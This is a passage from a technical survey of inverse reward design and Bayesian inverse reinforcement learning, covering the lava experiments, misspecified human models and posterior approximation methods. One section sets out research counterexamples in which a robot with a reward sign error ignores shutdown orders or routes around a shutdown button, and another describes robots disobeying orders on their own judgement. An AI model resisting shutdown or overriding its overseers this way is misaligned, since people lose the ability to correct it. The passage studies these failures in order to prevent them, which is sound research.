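The difficult part of the formula is Z(w). It takes a different value for each candidate w, so it does not cancel when the robot compares candidates, as P(D) does in Bayes' rule. The sum covers a huge or infinite number of possible reward functions, and each term requires the robot to solve a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations:

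- The robot samples a limited number of reward functions, plans with each and sums over those. Adding the candidate w itself to the sum helped in practice.
- The robot replaces the sum over reward functions with a sum over routes through the training map, raised to the power β. This amounts to working out how it would behave under Alice's function in training, pretending that she had demonstrated that behaviour β times, and learning from the imaginary demonstrations.

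### From a wide posterior to a detour

Suppose one of the features counts lava cells. No route on the training map crosses lava, so the lava count is zero whatever Alice writes. The lava weight is therefore multiplied by zero in the numerator and in every term of Z(w), so the likelihood is the same for every value of that weight. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for the lava weight equals its prior. The dirt and grass weights do affect the routes, so their posterior can narrow.

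The robot's behavior under this uncertainty depends on how it plans. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 and the prior for the lava weight is uniform between −10 and 10. A four-step shortcut crosses one lava cell, while a detour over familiar ground takes eight steps.

| Route | Posterior mean | Average over the worst 10% of cases | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | −4 | −13 | −14 |
| Detour | −8 | −8 | −8 |

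A robot that maximises expected reward takes the shortcut, because the good and bad possibilities for lava average out to zero. Keeping the whole posterior makes no difference here, for the reason given in the first section. A robot that plans for the bad cases takes the detour. The expected-reward robot would also take the detour, without any risk aversion, if the prior ran from −20 to 0, because the shortcut would then have a mean of −14.

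Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used worst-case planning. Their robot samples weights from the posterior and looks for the route that does best under the sampled weights least favourable to that route.

### The lava experiment

"Inverse Reward Design" tested the method on grid maps called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test map was 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. One robot took the written reward literally. Two others each used one of the two approximations to infer a posterior, then planned for the worst case. The experiment measured the share of runs in which the robot's route touched lava.

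In the simplest version, the robot had an indicator for lava that was never active in training. Another version modelled reward hacking, in which a system finds a loophole in its reward. Two sensors gave matching readings for every cell on the training map, but on the test map one sensor registered lava as the target and the other registered it as grass. Training behaviour shows how much weight the two sensors should have together, but not how to divide it between them. The worst-case robot therefore heads for a target that both sensors register as the target.

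The harder versions had no lava indicator. In each cell, the robot observed 50 numbers drawn from a bell curve that depended on the terrain. The designer wanted to give the target a reward of 1, dirt 0.1 and grass −0.2. To do this, the designer either fitted a linear function to 1,000 sample readings from those terrains, or trained a classifier to recognise the terrains and attached the rewards to its output. Either way, lava got an arbitrary reward. But with 50 weights and only three known terrains, many reward functions lead to the same behaviour in training and assign different rewards to lava, so the posterior over lava's reward can be wide even without a lava feature.

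The robots that inferred a posterior touched lava much less often than the literal robot. They avoided it reliably when they had indicators, and did about as well with the linear function on raw readings. The classifier version was much harder for every robot, because each cell was a separate chance to mistake lava for the target and the reward was no longer a linear function of the readings.

This is good evidence that the full method works on small maps with simulated designers. It does not show how much the posterior and the planning method each contribute, because no robot combined the posterior with ordinary expected-reward planning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also chose their planning method by comparing several on the two versions with indicators, which may have inflated the results for those versions.

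### Features and candidate rewards

The posterior can be uncertain about lava's reward only if the prior includes reward functions that assign lava different rewards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that sees terrain as red, green and blue values. Suppose the target is yellow, grass is green and lava is red. Yellow light is red plus green, so a linear function that gives yellow a reward of 1 and green a reward of −0.2 must give red a reward of 1.2. If the training evidence determines the first two rewards, the robot will be sure that lava is better than the target. Worst-case planning cannot help, because every remaining candidate function gives lava the same reward.

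*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar result in simulations. When the true reward was a quadratic function of the features but the prior allowed only linear ones, the posterior became narrow while regret in new environments stayed high.

### Where the planner puts zero

The arbitrary baseline of a reward function doesn't affect a robot's choice when it maximises expected reward, but it can change that choice when the robot plans for the worst case. Suppose the robot has two candidate reward functions and two routes.

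| Zero point | Shortcut under candidates 1 and 2 | Detour under candidates 1 and 2 | Worst-case choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 5 and 2 | 1 and 3 | Shortcut |
| Detour set to zero | 4 and −1 | 0 and 0 | Detour |

Both rows describe the same preferences, with the shortcut better than the detour by 4 under candidate 1 and worse by 1 under candidate 2. But once the detour's reward is set to zero under both candidates, the robot will take another route only if that route is better under both.

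Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three zero points for the reward. If the starting position counts as zero, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. If zero is the average behaviour in training, the robot falls back on roughly what it would have done there. The third option compares each route with all the others available. The training average did best, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps. The researchers expected the right choice of zero point to vary with the situation.

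*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) shows how much this choice can matter. A demonstrator crossed only white cells, which left the penalty for red cells unclear. Two robots planned with the same 2,000 posterior samples, and both optimized only for the worst 5% of cases. The robot that measured total reward still took a shortcut through one red cell, because white cells might carry a penalty too and the long way round crossed more of them. The robot that measured its reward relative to the demonstrator's avoided red completely. A robot that used the posterior mean cut through the red cells.

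*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) explains that a robot measured against a demonstrator imitates where the posterior is wide and can improve on the demonstrator where the posterior is narrow. The method's designer still chooses the zero point for reward. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), for instance, the written reward averages zero under a reference policy.

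The planner can apply the worst case to a whole route or to each step separately. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the step-by-step version avoided lava more robustly. They suggest this is because a different sample can supply the worst value for each terrain, whereas for a whole route a single sample has to assign low values to every terrain at once.

Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Be Cautious*, found a similar effect with pictures. Their systems earned 1 for naming a handwritten digit correctly and 0.25 for asking for help with any picture. They then showed the systems pictures of clothing. A system that relied on a single neural network to predict rewards asked for help less than 2% of the time. A system that planned for the most pessimistic of 20 networks asked 89% of the time when it treated each picture as a separate problem. When it looked for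 one policy that did well across all the pictures, it asked only 29% of the time. With familiar digits, even the more cautious version asked only 2% of the time. The clothing pictures had no rewards of their own, so the experiment measures how often each system asked for help but not whether asking was the better choice.

### The price of avoiding the unfamiliar

A robot that avoids lava because it is unfamiliar will also avoid a harmless new floor covering. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it would even avoid a giant pot of gold. In the shortcut example, caution lowers the average reward by 4 units if the prior is accurate. Caution may still be worthwhile if the principal is risk-averse or the prior is too optimistic about new terrain, but the posterior does not show whether either is true.

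Brown and colleagues argue that the answer should depend on the application. An autonomous car should treat a strange object on the road as a hazard, while a vacuum cleaner that meets an unfamiliar floor pattern has much less to lose. Their method lets the user choose a number λ between 0 and 1 and maximises

λ · (expected reward) + (1 − λ) · CVaR

If the route example uses the worst 10% of cases, the robot takes the detour when λ is below about 0.56 and the shortcut when λ is above that.

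Asking Alice would be better than choosing either route outright if she could say exactly how bad lava is. The robot would then take the shortcut only if the lava weight were above −4. Before any penalty for asking, it would average −3.1 and never do worse than the detour's −8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected such follow-up questions to be essential, and later researchers have mostly tried to get more evidence from the designer.

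### Getting more evidence from the designer

A wider range of training environments is one source of evidence. In the study by Ratner and colleagues, the designer writes a separate reward function for each environment, and the robot multiplies the likelihoods. The robot can then learn something about a feature's weight even if the feature affects behaviour in only one environment. This method most clearly outperformed writing a single function when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant features. The two approaches did about equally well when each environment contained only two features or all five.

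More environments do not help if the designer only shows what is best in each. Mindermann and colleagues imagine Alice programming an assistant to book flights. With her reward function, the assistant correctly picks a nonstop flight for $7, so she doesn't notice that she forgot to penalise overnight flights. Inverse reward design learns only that the $7 flight was best. Their active version has Alice choose between two reward functions, one that would lead the assistant to book an overnight flight for $6 and another that would lead it to book a daytime flight for $8. Her choice shows how she weighs price against flying overnight, even though neither flight is the best available.

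These small questions also make Z(w) easy to compute, since the sum covers only the functions offered. In simulations, even randomly chosen small questions led to lower regret in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five answers. The method planned with the posterior mean, so it reduced uncertainty without adding caution. It also could not learn about lava because, as Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge, no question about behaviour in the training environment can reveal the weight of a feature absent from it.

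*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) has the robot choose the environments for which the designer writes reward functions. The robot looks for a situation where it would learn the most from the designer's next reward function, and the current function tends to fail in such situations. In a simplified driving task, 14 robotics experts wrote reward functions for situations chosen by this method, at random, or by a measure of difficulty. The method's choices led to the fewest violations, such as collisions, in held-out situations. Some of the situations it found were near misses that an automatic check for collisions would not have flagged. But the robot can propose only situations its simulator or dataset contains, so someone still has to include hazards such as lava. He and Dragan warn of unanticipated failures if the real world is drastically different.

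*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) dealt with this by continuing to ask questions after deployment. The robot collects the environments it meets, asks about them in batches and plans cautiously in the meantime. When each batch introduced new features, the robot needed about 40 updates to reach optimal performance, compared with at most 30 when all the features were present from the start. Each update is one answer about one environment, so a question about a batch of five requires five answers. Liampas tried asking for one answer per batch, but the posterior then did not converge on a reward function.

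While the robot was learning, caution still made it stay near its starting point and give up a lot of reward until the posterior was nearly certain. Of the planners Liampas tried, the best subtracted the variance of the reward from its mean. Unlike worst-case planning, this rule can reject an option that is better in every possible case. In the route example, the lava weight has a variance of about 33, so the shortcut scores about −37, and the robot would choose a certain loss of 30 over a route that could never lose more than 14. The answers came from a simulated person who knew the true reward function, and Liampas notes that a real person would find it much harder to judge between candidate functions.

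## Wrong models of the human: how a posterior becomes sure of the wrong preference

The robots in the lava experiments used roughly the right model of how their simulated designers chose reward functions. Real people don't follow a formula that a robot could know exactly, and keeping the full posterior does not protect a system that has a wrong model of the human.

### Fifty choices and a false conclusion

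Suppose a person prefers B to A but, from habit, picks A 60% of the time. The system considers two hypotheses and gives them equal prior probability. A person who prefers A should pick it 70% of the time, and a person who prefers B should pick A 30% of the time. Neither hypothesis allows for habit. Each choice of A multiplies the odds for "prefers A" by 7/3, and each choice of B divides them by the same number, so the log odds for the wrong answer grow on average by

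0.6 · ln(7/3) − 0.4 · ln(7/3) ≈ 0.17

per choice. If the person picks A in 30 of the first 50 choices, the odds reach (7/3)^10, or about 4,784 to 1. The posterior is now 99.98% sure of the wrong preference, which makes it practically the same as a point estimate. With the stakes of the travel assistant in the first section, where booking the wrong holiday loses 30 units, a reliable answer from the person would seem to be worth only 0.006. The assistant would not ask.

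After 50 choices, there is about a 90% chance that the odds wrongly favour A. More evidence generally concentrates a posterior on whichever hypothesis comes closest to predicting what people do. Here that hypothesis is "prefers A", because a rate of 60% is closer to 70% than to 30%.

### Options the person never considered

A human model also includes the options open to the person. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because it is the only one they notice. The shop also sells a cheaper pack with more peanuts and dull packaging. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer a taste for flashy packaging. If it expects shoppers to pick their preferred pack 70% of the time, ten such purchases will move it from even odds to 4,784 to 1 in favor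 of that taste. The purchases are not evidence of the taste, because a shopper who notices only one pack will buy it whichever they prefer.

Freedman and colleagues tested this kind of mistake on four grid maps. A simulated person demonstrated the best route on their list, and the robot computed one posterior with the correct list and another with a wrong one. It then planned with the mean of each. Regret here is the reward lost by using the wrong list, so it is negative when the wrong list happens to earn more reward.

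| Where the best route appears | How the robot's list differs from the person's | Typical effect on confidence | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| On both lists | Leaves out some of the person's routes | Too high | 0.04 |
| On both lists | Adds routes the person did not have | Too low | −0.04 |
| On both lists | Does both | Too high | −0.001 |
| Only on the robot's list | Adds routes the person did not have | Too low | 0.23 |
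| Only on the robot's list | Does both | No clear direction | 2.06 |

Median regret was zero in every row, so most mistakes did not change the robot's plan. The high average in the last row comes from a few cases with very high regret, the worst at 24.7. In these cases, the person has only poor routes to choose from and picks the least bad one, which is long and crosses a lot of lava. Every other route on the robot's list is shorter and crosses less lava, so the robot concludes that the person likes long routes and lava.

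The width of the posterior is not a reliable warning of this. In another test, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the robot's list included one that avoided the lava and stopped elsewhere. The robot's posterior was wider than it should have been, but its mean still led to a bad plan. Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a long list of options, because leaving out routes the person had was part of the worst combination.

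### Missing features and a reversed sign

A robot's model may also be wrong about what people could care about. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) simulates a person who repeatedly orders a robot to take one of ten actions. The robot treats the orders as evidence about how much the person values each of ten features, and it can disobey. If its model is right and the person sometimes makes mistakes, it earns more reward on average than a robot that follows every order.

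The robot disobeyed more often than it should have when its model was missing features, and it could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. An order given for a good reason can look like a mistake to a robot whose model lacks the relevant feature. When the model had irrelevant extra features, the robot was more obedient than with the correct model, and in the long run it still gained as much as possible from acting on its own judgement.

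These simulations used the maximum-likelihood estimate, the reward function that makes the orders most probable. Milli and colleagues proved that a wrong β does not change the actions of a robot that uses this estimate, because it scales all the estimated weights by the same factor and so preserves the ranking of actions. A wrong β can change the actions of a robot that plans with the posterior mean, because β determines how far the evidence outweighs the prior. A point estimate can therefore be more robust than a posterior to this error, although it gives the robot no reason to ask questions.

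*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives the counterexamples to the off-switch result mentioned in an earlier section. The robot has a correct prior over an unknown number θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and learns its value from the person's orders. But in 10% of cases a programmer has made a sign error in the rule that turns θ into a reward.

| Reward function | Safe action | Risky action if θ = 0 | Risky action if θ = 1 |
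|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 2 | −50 |
| With the sign error | 1 | 2 | 54 |

The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever it believes about θ, because 2 and 54 are both more than 1. In 5% of cases this loses 50 units, which lowers the average by 2.5. The person can never gain more than 2, so no strategy gives a positive average.

Adding a shutdown instruction does not help if the robot decides whether to follow it. Shutting down is worth 0, and the faulty robot expects at least 2 from carrying on. Although it is uncertain about θ, it is sure the payoff is positive, so it has no reason to defer.

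Carey found that a hard-wired shutdown works better. The person orders the safe action and stops any robot that starts on the risky one, which gives an average of 0.9. This fails if the robot can reach the risky outcome by a path without a button. The robot takes that path because it expects people to sometimes press the button by mistake. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down makes it shut down even when it is working properly. Giving it exactly the reward it expected from carrying on works if avoiding the button slightly reduces its reward, but not if avoiding the button slightly increases it.

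Proofs that an agent will accept shutdown depend on assumptions that these errors can violate. *Human Control* (2023), for example, proves that an assistance-game agent shuts down on request under four conditions, including that the person never asks for an unnecessary shutdown and that the agent knows what the person has observed. Carey argues for a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, so that it still works if the prior or the reward function is wrong.

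### How much harm a small error can do

The error in the habit example is large, since the person picks A twice as often as the system expects from someone who prefers B. Researchers disagree about how much it matters when the error is smaller.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied maximum-likelihood estimates and found reasons for both worry and hope. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, they could construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes but whose inferred reward is badly wrong. The construction alters the person's behaviour only at the exact actions that appear in the demonstrations, which is unlikely to happen by accident. Under a condition called strong log-concavity, they proved that

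average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) · average divergence between person and model

Here the constant c measures how strongly the condition holds, and the divergence is a standard measure of how badly the model predicts the person's actions. Roughly, the condition requires that once an action starts to become less likely as the reward parameter rises, it never becomes more likely again as the parameter rises further. If the condition holds, a better human model guarantees a tighter limit on the error.

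Hong and colleagues ran experiments on grid maps and Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft. Simulated people overestimated their control, put too much weight on the near future, misjudged the physics or were still learning to play. In every case, small modelling errors led to small reward errors. The researchers also trained a model to imitate ten real players and treated it as the true model of human play. As they moved the assumed model from near-perfect play towards the imitation, the reward error fell. These results are encouraging, but each task had only one unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad. Human preferences have many more dimensions, and errors in them can go unnoticed.

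Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied which errors in the model of the human are harmless even in the worst case, given unlimited data. A system that assumes Boltzmann choice will still find the best policy if, in every state, the person tries every action sometimes and takes the best action most often. The habit violates this condition. The system can rank all policies correctly only if its sole error is a wrong value of β. A system that assumes people never make mistakes cannot tolerate any error in its model.

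A wrong discount rate, the rate at which later rewards lose value, is more dangerous. Suppose a reward function gives a reward of 990 for entering a room and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later. The two cancel for someone who values each step at 0.99 of the one before. For someone whose rate is 0.98, the visit is worth 10. A system that assumes 0.99 cannot infer from behaviour whether the reward function includes these two terms, and if they are large enough, even a tiny error in the rate makes them outweigh everything else. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the damage as a distance from 0, where two reward functions rank all policies the same way, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. The standard models cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5 if there is any error, however small, in the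 discount rate or in the assumptions about how the environment responds to actions.

They also criticise the squared error that Hong and colleagues used. Doubling a reward function changes no preference but can produce a large squared error, while the squared error between a reward function with tiny values and its negative is small even though they express opposite preferences. Their own measure has the drawback of ignoring how strong preferences are, so reversing the preferences of someone who barely cares counts as much as reversing those of someone who cares a great deal.

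The two sets of results are compatible. Hong and colleagues show that several natural biases do limited harm in simple tasks, while Skalse and Abate show that serious harm remains possible if any reward function is allowed. A prior that makes huge offsetting rewards improbable should reduce the danger, provided it does not also exclude the true reward function. It therefore seems reasonable to expect better human models to help, but not to treat a small prediction error as proof that the inferred preferences are nearly right.

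*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a guarantee for demonstrators who act exactly as someone with slightly different preferences would. For them, the learned reward carries over to new environments about as well as their own behaviour does, apart from an error that shrinks with more data. The guarantee doesn't cover the person with the habit, because they act like someone with the opposite preference.

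Economists have found similar jumps in beliefs. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) describes a 2020 result by Frick, Iijima and Ishii in which people learn from each other's actions, and arbitrarily small misperceptions about what others are like can make everyone certain of something false. The 2026 paper shows that a slight error in a person's model can greatly change their long-run beliefs even when they learn alone and directly from data.

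### Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that learning both the human model and the preferences from behaviour requires further assumptions. They divide a person into a reward function and a planner, the process that turns the reward function into behaviour, rationally or not. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

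Someone who always picks A might want A and choose well, want B and always choose the worse option, or want nothing in particular and pick A mechanically. Watching them in more situations does not show which explanation is right, because each can be extended to fit whatever they do next.

Scientists often deal with this ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. All three explanations are nearly as short as any that fits the behaviour, since each needs little more than a description of the behaviour itself. Reversing both the reward function and the planner also adds almost nothing to a program's length, so a prior based on simplicity cannot distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, informally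 and without proof, that an account people would find reasonable, with a detailed list of human biases, is probably longer.

They conclude that a system needs normative assumptions about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational, and that observation cannot supply them. Boltzmann choice is one such assumption. People seem to share many of these assumptions already, since they often agree about when someone else has made a mistake.

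### What the remedies do to the habit example

The table shows how four changes to the system affect its conclusions when the person picks A in 30 of 50 choices or in 300 of 500. All hypotheses start with equal probability.

| System | After 50 choices | After 500 choices |
|---|---|---|
| Original system | 4,784 to 1 for A over B | More than 10^36 to 1 for A over B |
| Counts each choice as a tenth of an observation | 2.3 to 1 for A over B | 4,784 to 1 for A over B |
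| Infers the person's reliability, from 50% to 100% | 11 to 1 for A over B | 270,000 to 1 for A over B |
| Adds "none of the above" | 1.9 to 1 for A over "none of the above" | 4,400 to 1 for "none of the above" over A |
| Adds "prefers B but picks A 60% of the time from habit" | 3.1 to 1 for the habit over A | 80,000 to 1 for the habit over A |

**Tempering.** Counting each choice as a fraction of an observation is called tempering. It raises the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1:

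P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R)^η · P(R)

With η = 0.1, the system still favors the wrong preference after 50 choices, but with only 70% confidence. With the travel assistant's stakes, it would ask before booking. This protection is temporary because ten times as much data restores the original confidence. Tempering also slows learning when the model is right. If the person picked B in 35 of 50 choices, as the model predicts for someone who prefers B, tempering would reduce the odds in favor of B from about 23 million to 1 down to 5.4 to 1. In this example, tempering has the same effect as assuming a β one tenth as large.

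A system that infers β, the person's reliability, instead of fixing it in advance concludes that the person prefers A but is careless. That explanation perfectly fits someone who chooses A 60% of the time, so the system still becomes confident in the wrong preference, but more slowly. Inferring β helps when people are noisier or more careful than the designer assumed, but it does not correct a bias that consistently favours one option.

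A **"none of the above"** hypothesis treats every rate of choosing A as equally likely and includes no assumption about preferences. After about 90 choices, it becomes more probable than "prefers A". The system should then stop relying on the inferred preference and either ask or fall back on something safe. Freedman and colleagues recommend a similar response when a person makes a choice that isn't on the robot's list of possible choices. But if the system also infers reliability, "prefers A" explains the choices just as well and remains nearly twice as probable, so the system gets no warning.

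Adding the habit to the model leads to the right answer, but only because somebody thought of the habit and the original model assumes that people who prefer A pick it exactly 70% of the time. If the model allows any reliability and any strength of habit, a careless person who prefers A and a person who prefers B but picks A out of habit can produce identical choices. The odds between those two explanations then stay at their prior value. This is still an improvement, because the system remains uncertain and has a reason to seek other evidence. The results on missing features and option lists also favour models that are too broad over ones that are too narrow. But Carey points out that a system cannot practically reason about every possible world and every possible value function. In neural networks it is also harder to see what the prior includes, as the section on RewardUQ explains.

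Checking predictions against new choices can reveal a fault in the original system's model, but not which preference is right. The system predicts that the human will choose A 70% of the time, but the actual rate is about 60%. In another 50 choices, the human would choose A about 30 times instead of 35, which could easily be chance. In another 500, the human would choose A about 300 times instead of 350, nearly five standard deviations too few. The check would find nothing wrong with the system that infers reliability, because it correctly predicts the 60% rate.

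Milli and colleagues designed a check for features missing from a robot's model of human preferences. Their robot obeys the first ten orders, then works out whether a maximum-likelihood estimate based on each order alone would have led it to obey that order. If the model has the right features, the estimates should nearly always lead to obedience. If they often don't, the robot keeps obeying. In simulations, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and about as well when none were. The check relies on a property of maximum-likelihood estimates, and they knew of no equally simple test for a robot that uses the posterior mean.

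Carey describes a fault that such checks miss. Suppose a robot treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. It perfectly predicts that the person will choose "the action" every time, but it always performs the bad version when it acts for itself.

Testing under changed conditions is more informative than collecting more data of the same kind. If a person habitually picks the option on the left, swapping A and B should change their choices, whereas a careless person who prefers A should still pick it 60% of the time. This test relies on the normative assumption that people do not care which side their choice is on, which most would accept here. Developers can also try a method on simulated people who break its assumptions, though this covers only the errors they think to simulate. *MAVRL* (2026), which learns from several kinds of feedback, includes tests where the comparisons come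 from a simulated person who chooses almost at random, with a β of 0.01, while the model sets β to 5.

### When there may be no preference to find

All of these systems except the one with "none of the above" assume that the person prefers A or B. Even if the person has no settled ranking, the original system still reaches odds of 4,784 to 1 from the same 50 choices. *The Specification Trap* objects that a posterior over utility functions leaves out this possibility. It notes that the same recorded choice might express a deep commitment, a passing whim, social pressure or a misunderstanding, and argues that more records of the same kind cannot show which of these should count.

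*The Specification Trap* argues that Benavoli and colleagues' proposal to learn several utility functions does not fully answer this, because the system must still choose one action. It then has to weigh the values against each other, choose arbitrarily or ask a person, and asking about every decision is impractical.

The objection is strongest for systems that act on their own across many situations. The paper accepts that a fixed specification is often adequate for a limited tool that people monitor from outside, and asking is practical if real conflicts between values are rare. "None of the above" can represent part of this doubt, since it gains probability if the person's choices fit no single ranking, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The designer still has to decide separately what the system should do for such a person.

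## Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning tested against a reference posterior

A system with the right prior and the right human model can still be overconfident, because it usually has to approximate the posterior. Researchers can isolate the approximation error in simulation by generating demonstrations from an expert who follows the assumed human model. They then compute a reference posterior with a slow but accurate method and compare faster methods against it. A 2026 experiment did this on 100 small tasks in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a posterior over reward functions from an expert's demonstrations.

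### Sampling one reward function at a time

PolicyWalk, Ramachandran and Amir's 2007 algorithm, uses the step-by-step sampling outlined in the first section. It saves computation by keeping the best policy for the current reward function. When it proposes a slightly different reward function, it checks whether that policy is still the best one and updates it only if it is not. The average of the reward functions it visits estimates the posterior mean.

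Ramachandran and Amir proved that the number of steps needed grows only with the square of the number of states. The proof assumes a uniform prior and a limit on rewards that shrinks as the number of states grows. This limit affects the posterior, although they considered it harmless because multiplying every reward by the same positive constant leaves the best policy unchanged. With β fixed, smaller rewards make the expert's choices look closer to random, so the guarantee covers only cases where the evidence is fairly weak.

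### The case for the MAP estimate

Choi and Kim argued in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011) that the MAP estimate is a better choice than the posterior mean. The mean averages over every reward function, including those under which the expert's behaviour would be a mistake, so the best policy for the mean can differ from what the expert did. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) repeats the argument.

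Their example has five states in a row. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other returns to the left end. The reward is 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 in between, so the expert always tries to move right. The learner must infer the two end rewards, given that both lie between 0 and 1. The best policy for the MAP estimate matches the expert's, while the best policy for the posterior mean keeps the agent at the left end once it is there.

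The prior favoured the MAP estimate because it peaked at the true rewards, so the MAP estimate would have been exactly right before the learner saw any behaviour. The mean would not have been, because cutting the prior off at 0 and 1 moves its averages to about 0.47 for the left end and 0.54 for the right. If a move past either end leaves the expert in place, heading right from the left end is best only when the right end is worth at least about 3.9 times as much as the left end.

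The prior explains only part of this result, because with a uniform prior the MAP estimate still matched the expert and the mean did even worse. The other cause is the Boltzmann model of the human, which allows for mistakes although the expert in the example never makes any. Choi and Kim use a set of linear inequalities to describe the reward functions that make a given policy optimal, and any average of functions that satisfy these inequalities also satisfies them. So if the learner sees the expert's whole policy and assumes a β high enough to rule out mistakes, the policy will also be optimal for the mean. The mean can disagree with the expert only if the posterior allows for expert mistakes, and some disagreement is desirable when experts do make them.

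Choi and Kim also compared the MAP estimate with the posterior mean on large grid maps, using a uniform prior and the prior that had generated the rewards. The MAP policy lost less value in seven of eight comparisons. In their results with the uniform prior, MAP had larger errors in the reward weights in all four cases, for example 4.45 against 3.27, although they wrote that it was consistently better at recovering the weights. In a car race with 3,150 states, an expert who liked speed reached the goal in about 20 steps, while the MAP policy took 25 and the policy for the posterior mean took 33.

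These results are consistent with the proof that planning with the mean gives the highest expected reward, because that proof holds only when the mean is exact and the human model is correct. Here the demonstrations came from an expert who followed the best policy, and sampling was so slow that it produced no result for the two largest problems. The MAP estimate is therefore a sensible choice when the expert rarely errs, when the prior peaks near the truth, or when there is no time to sample properly. If the expert is as unreliable as the model assumes and the samples represent the posterior well, the mean should do better on average.

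### Working backwards from action values

PolicyWalk is slow because the prior is about rewards but the likelihood depends on action values, and getting from rewards to action values means solving a planning problem. Going the other way takes one line of arithmetic:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ · E[max Q(s′, a′)]

Here Q(s, a) is the value of action a in state s, s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions available in s′, and γ is the discount rate. If an action is worth 8 and leads to a state whose best action is worth 10, then with γ = 0.9 its immediate reward must be 8 − 9 = −1.

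*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* builds a sampler called ValueWalk on this shortcut. ValueWalk proposes a set of action values, computes the rewards they imply, and checks the values against the demonstrations and the rewards against the prior. The calculation is also smooth enough for the sampler to use gradients, so it can propose long steps that it will probably still accept. To separate the effect of gradients from that of the shortcut, the researchers also tested PolicyWalk with gradients. The table shows how many seconds each method needed to produce the equivalent of one independent sample.

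| Method | Grid with 9 states | Grid with 36 states | Grid with 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with gradients | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

With 144 states, using gradients made PolicyWalk about 13 times faster, and working with action values gave a further 24-fold speedup. On the nine-state grid, the rewards sampled by PolicyWalk and ValueWalk did not differ significantly in a statistical test.

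The samples also showed how the rewards of different states depend on each other. The expert on the nine-state grid headed for a corner where the task ended. This could mean that the corner was valuable, or that every other state was unpleasant and the expert wanted to end the task. The posterior therefore allowed a negative reward for the corner, but only together with negative rewards elsewhere. Reporting a separate interval for each state would not show this dependence.

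ValueWalk is still slow. On three standard control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, it took 2 to 19 hours, while a variational method called AVRIL took 1 to 5 minutes.

### Why a single set of action values makes AVRIL overconfident

Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, designed AVRIL for hospital records and similar data, where the learner cannot experiment. One neural network outputs a mean and a variance for the reward in each state. A second network outputs a single set of action values, which also serves as the learned policy. Training adjusts both networks to maximise

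(fit of Q to the demonstrations) − (distance of q from the prior) + λ · log q(Q(s, a) − γ · Q(s′, a′))

where q is the approximate posterior over rewards. The last term pushes q to give a high probability to the rewards that the action values imply, and the constraint weight λ sets how hard it pushes.

Chan and van der Schaar acknowledged that one set of action values cannot reflect a whole distribution of rewards. The effect on the width of q is easy to work out for one reward. Suppose the prior is a bell curve with standard deviation s, and the implied reward lies exactly at the centre of q. The parts of the objective that depend on the standard deviation σ of q are then

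½ · (1 − λ) · ln σ² − σ² / (2s²)

which is largest when σ = s · √(1 − λ). With λ near 0, q is as wide as the prior, and with λ = 1 it shrinks to a point. The number of demonstrations does not appear in the formula, so in this simplified case the stated uncertainty depends on a setting and not on the evidence.

In a grid with five actions, each state's reward enters the last term five times. If it enters the prior term once, the collapse comes at λ = 0.2. This is consistent with a nine-state test in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where accurate sampling gave standard deviations between 40 and 64. At λ = 0.1, AVRIL essentially returned the prior. At λ = 0.2, AVRIL's standard deviation was below 0.2 in five of the nine states, and at λ = 0.5 it was below 0.001 in eight of them. Chan and van der Schaar gave no rule for choosing λ.

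AVRIL still learns a good policy. On intensive-care records, it matched clinicians' decisions about ventilators and antibiotics more accurately than any of the methods Chan and van der Schaar compared it with. On a small grid, its uncertainty was highest where the expert had rarely been, as it should be, but Chan and van der Schaar did not check whether the intervals had the right width.

### QVIRL: a distribution over action values

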